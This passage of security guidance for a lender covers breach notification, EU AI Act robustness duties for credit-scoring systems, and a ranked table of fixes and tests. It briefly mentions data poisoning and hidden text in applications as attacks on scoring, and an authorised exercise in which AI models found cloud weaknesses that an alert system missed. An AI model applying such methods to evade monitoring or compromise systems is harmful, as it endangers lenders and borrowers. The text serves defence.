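Article 34 requires the lender to tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high. It makes an exception if the thief couldn't read the data, for instance because it was encrypted. A lender that keeps its own decryption key may therefore not have to write to thousands of borrowers after a theft from a backup service, provided the thief couldn't decrypt the files.

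The EU's AI Act classifies systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where relevant, measures against data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The duty falls mainly on the provider, and a lender that develops a scoring system for its own use is normally the provider. A lender that buys a finished product should ask the vendor for evidence that the product complies.

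An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The lender shouldn't postpone its own work, because Article 32 of the GDPR already applies.

### First fixes and their tests

The first fix should work against as many attackers as possible without depending on the lender noticing them. Deleting old payslips from suppliers' systems does this, because even a state can't steal a deleted file. Each fix in the table has a test with a clear result.

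| Order | Fix | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete suppliers' copies after a week and remove names before sending | Look for a month-old marked payslip with the supplier's own access | No copy in live storage or backups |
| 2 | Require a second login factor and close former employees' accounts | Try the last five leavers' accounts, and a current password alone | Every login fails |
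| 3 | Compare claims with documents in ordinary software and check contracts near the cut-offs | Submit ten invented applications with false start dates, five containing hidden text | All ten reach an officer |
| 4 | Require a signature and a second approval for settings | Change the divisor from five to four in a test copy | The software refuses to load it |
| 5 | Give each supplier a separate key with a spending cap | Exceed the cap on a test key | The provider blocks that key and live applications continue |
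| 6 | Take unneeded servers offline and send serious alerts to a person | Run a harmless break-in exercise on a Saturday night | Someone isolates the test machine within 30 minutes |

The second fix comes early because it takes little effort and helps against several routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate former employees as a risk that even amateurs can exploit, and a lender can check five old accounts in a few minutes. A second factor won't stop a thief who uses a program's key, so the lender still needs narrow keys.

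False claims come third because checking them takes staff time every day. The test should include applicants who fall just below the approval cut-off, where a false start date changes the result. If two of the ten applications get through, the lender should find out whether the software missed them or an officer approved them, since those failures need different fixes.

For the sixth fix, the lender should test its alert system as well as buy one. AISI had AI models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems. Every model found something worth fixing, but one basic commercial alert system flagged none of their activity. The lender should run its exercise with the platform's permission and without warning the staff on call. If nobody responds, it should fix the alerts before paying for a more elaborate test.

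After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised fixing vulnerabilities within hours, not days, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A small lender may not manage that for every program, so it should start with anything reachable from the internet and record how long each urgent fix takes. It can take a server offline if no fix is available and the server isn't needed for live applications.

The lender should repeat the ranking whenever it adds a supplier or a new place that returns scores, and otherwise at least every six months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. A year-old assessment may therefore rate attackers as lacking skills that they can now get from a model for $168.
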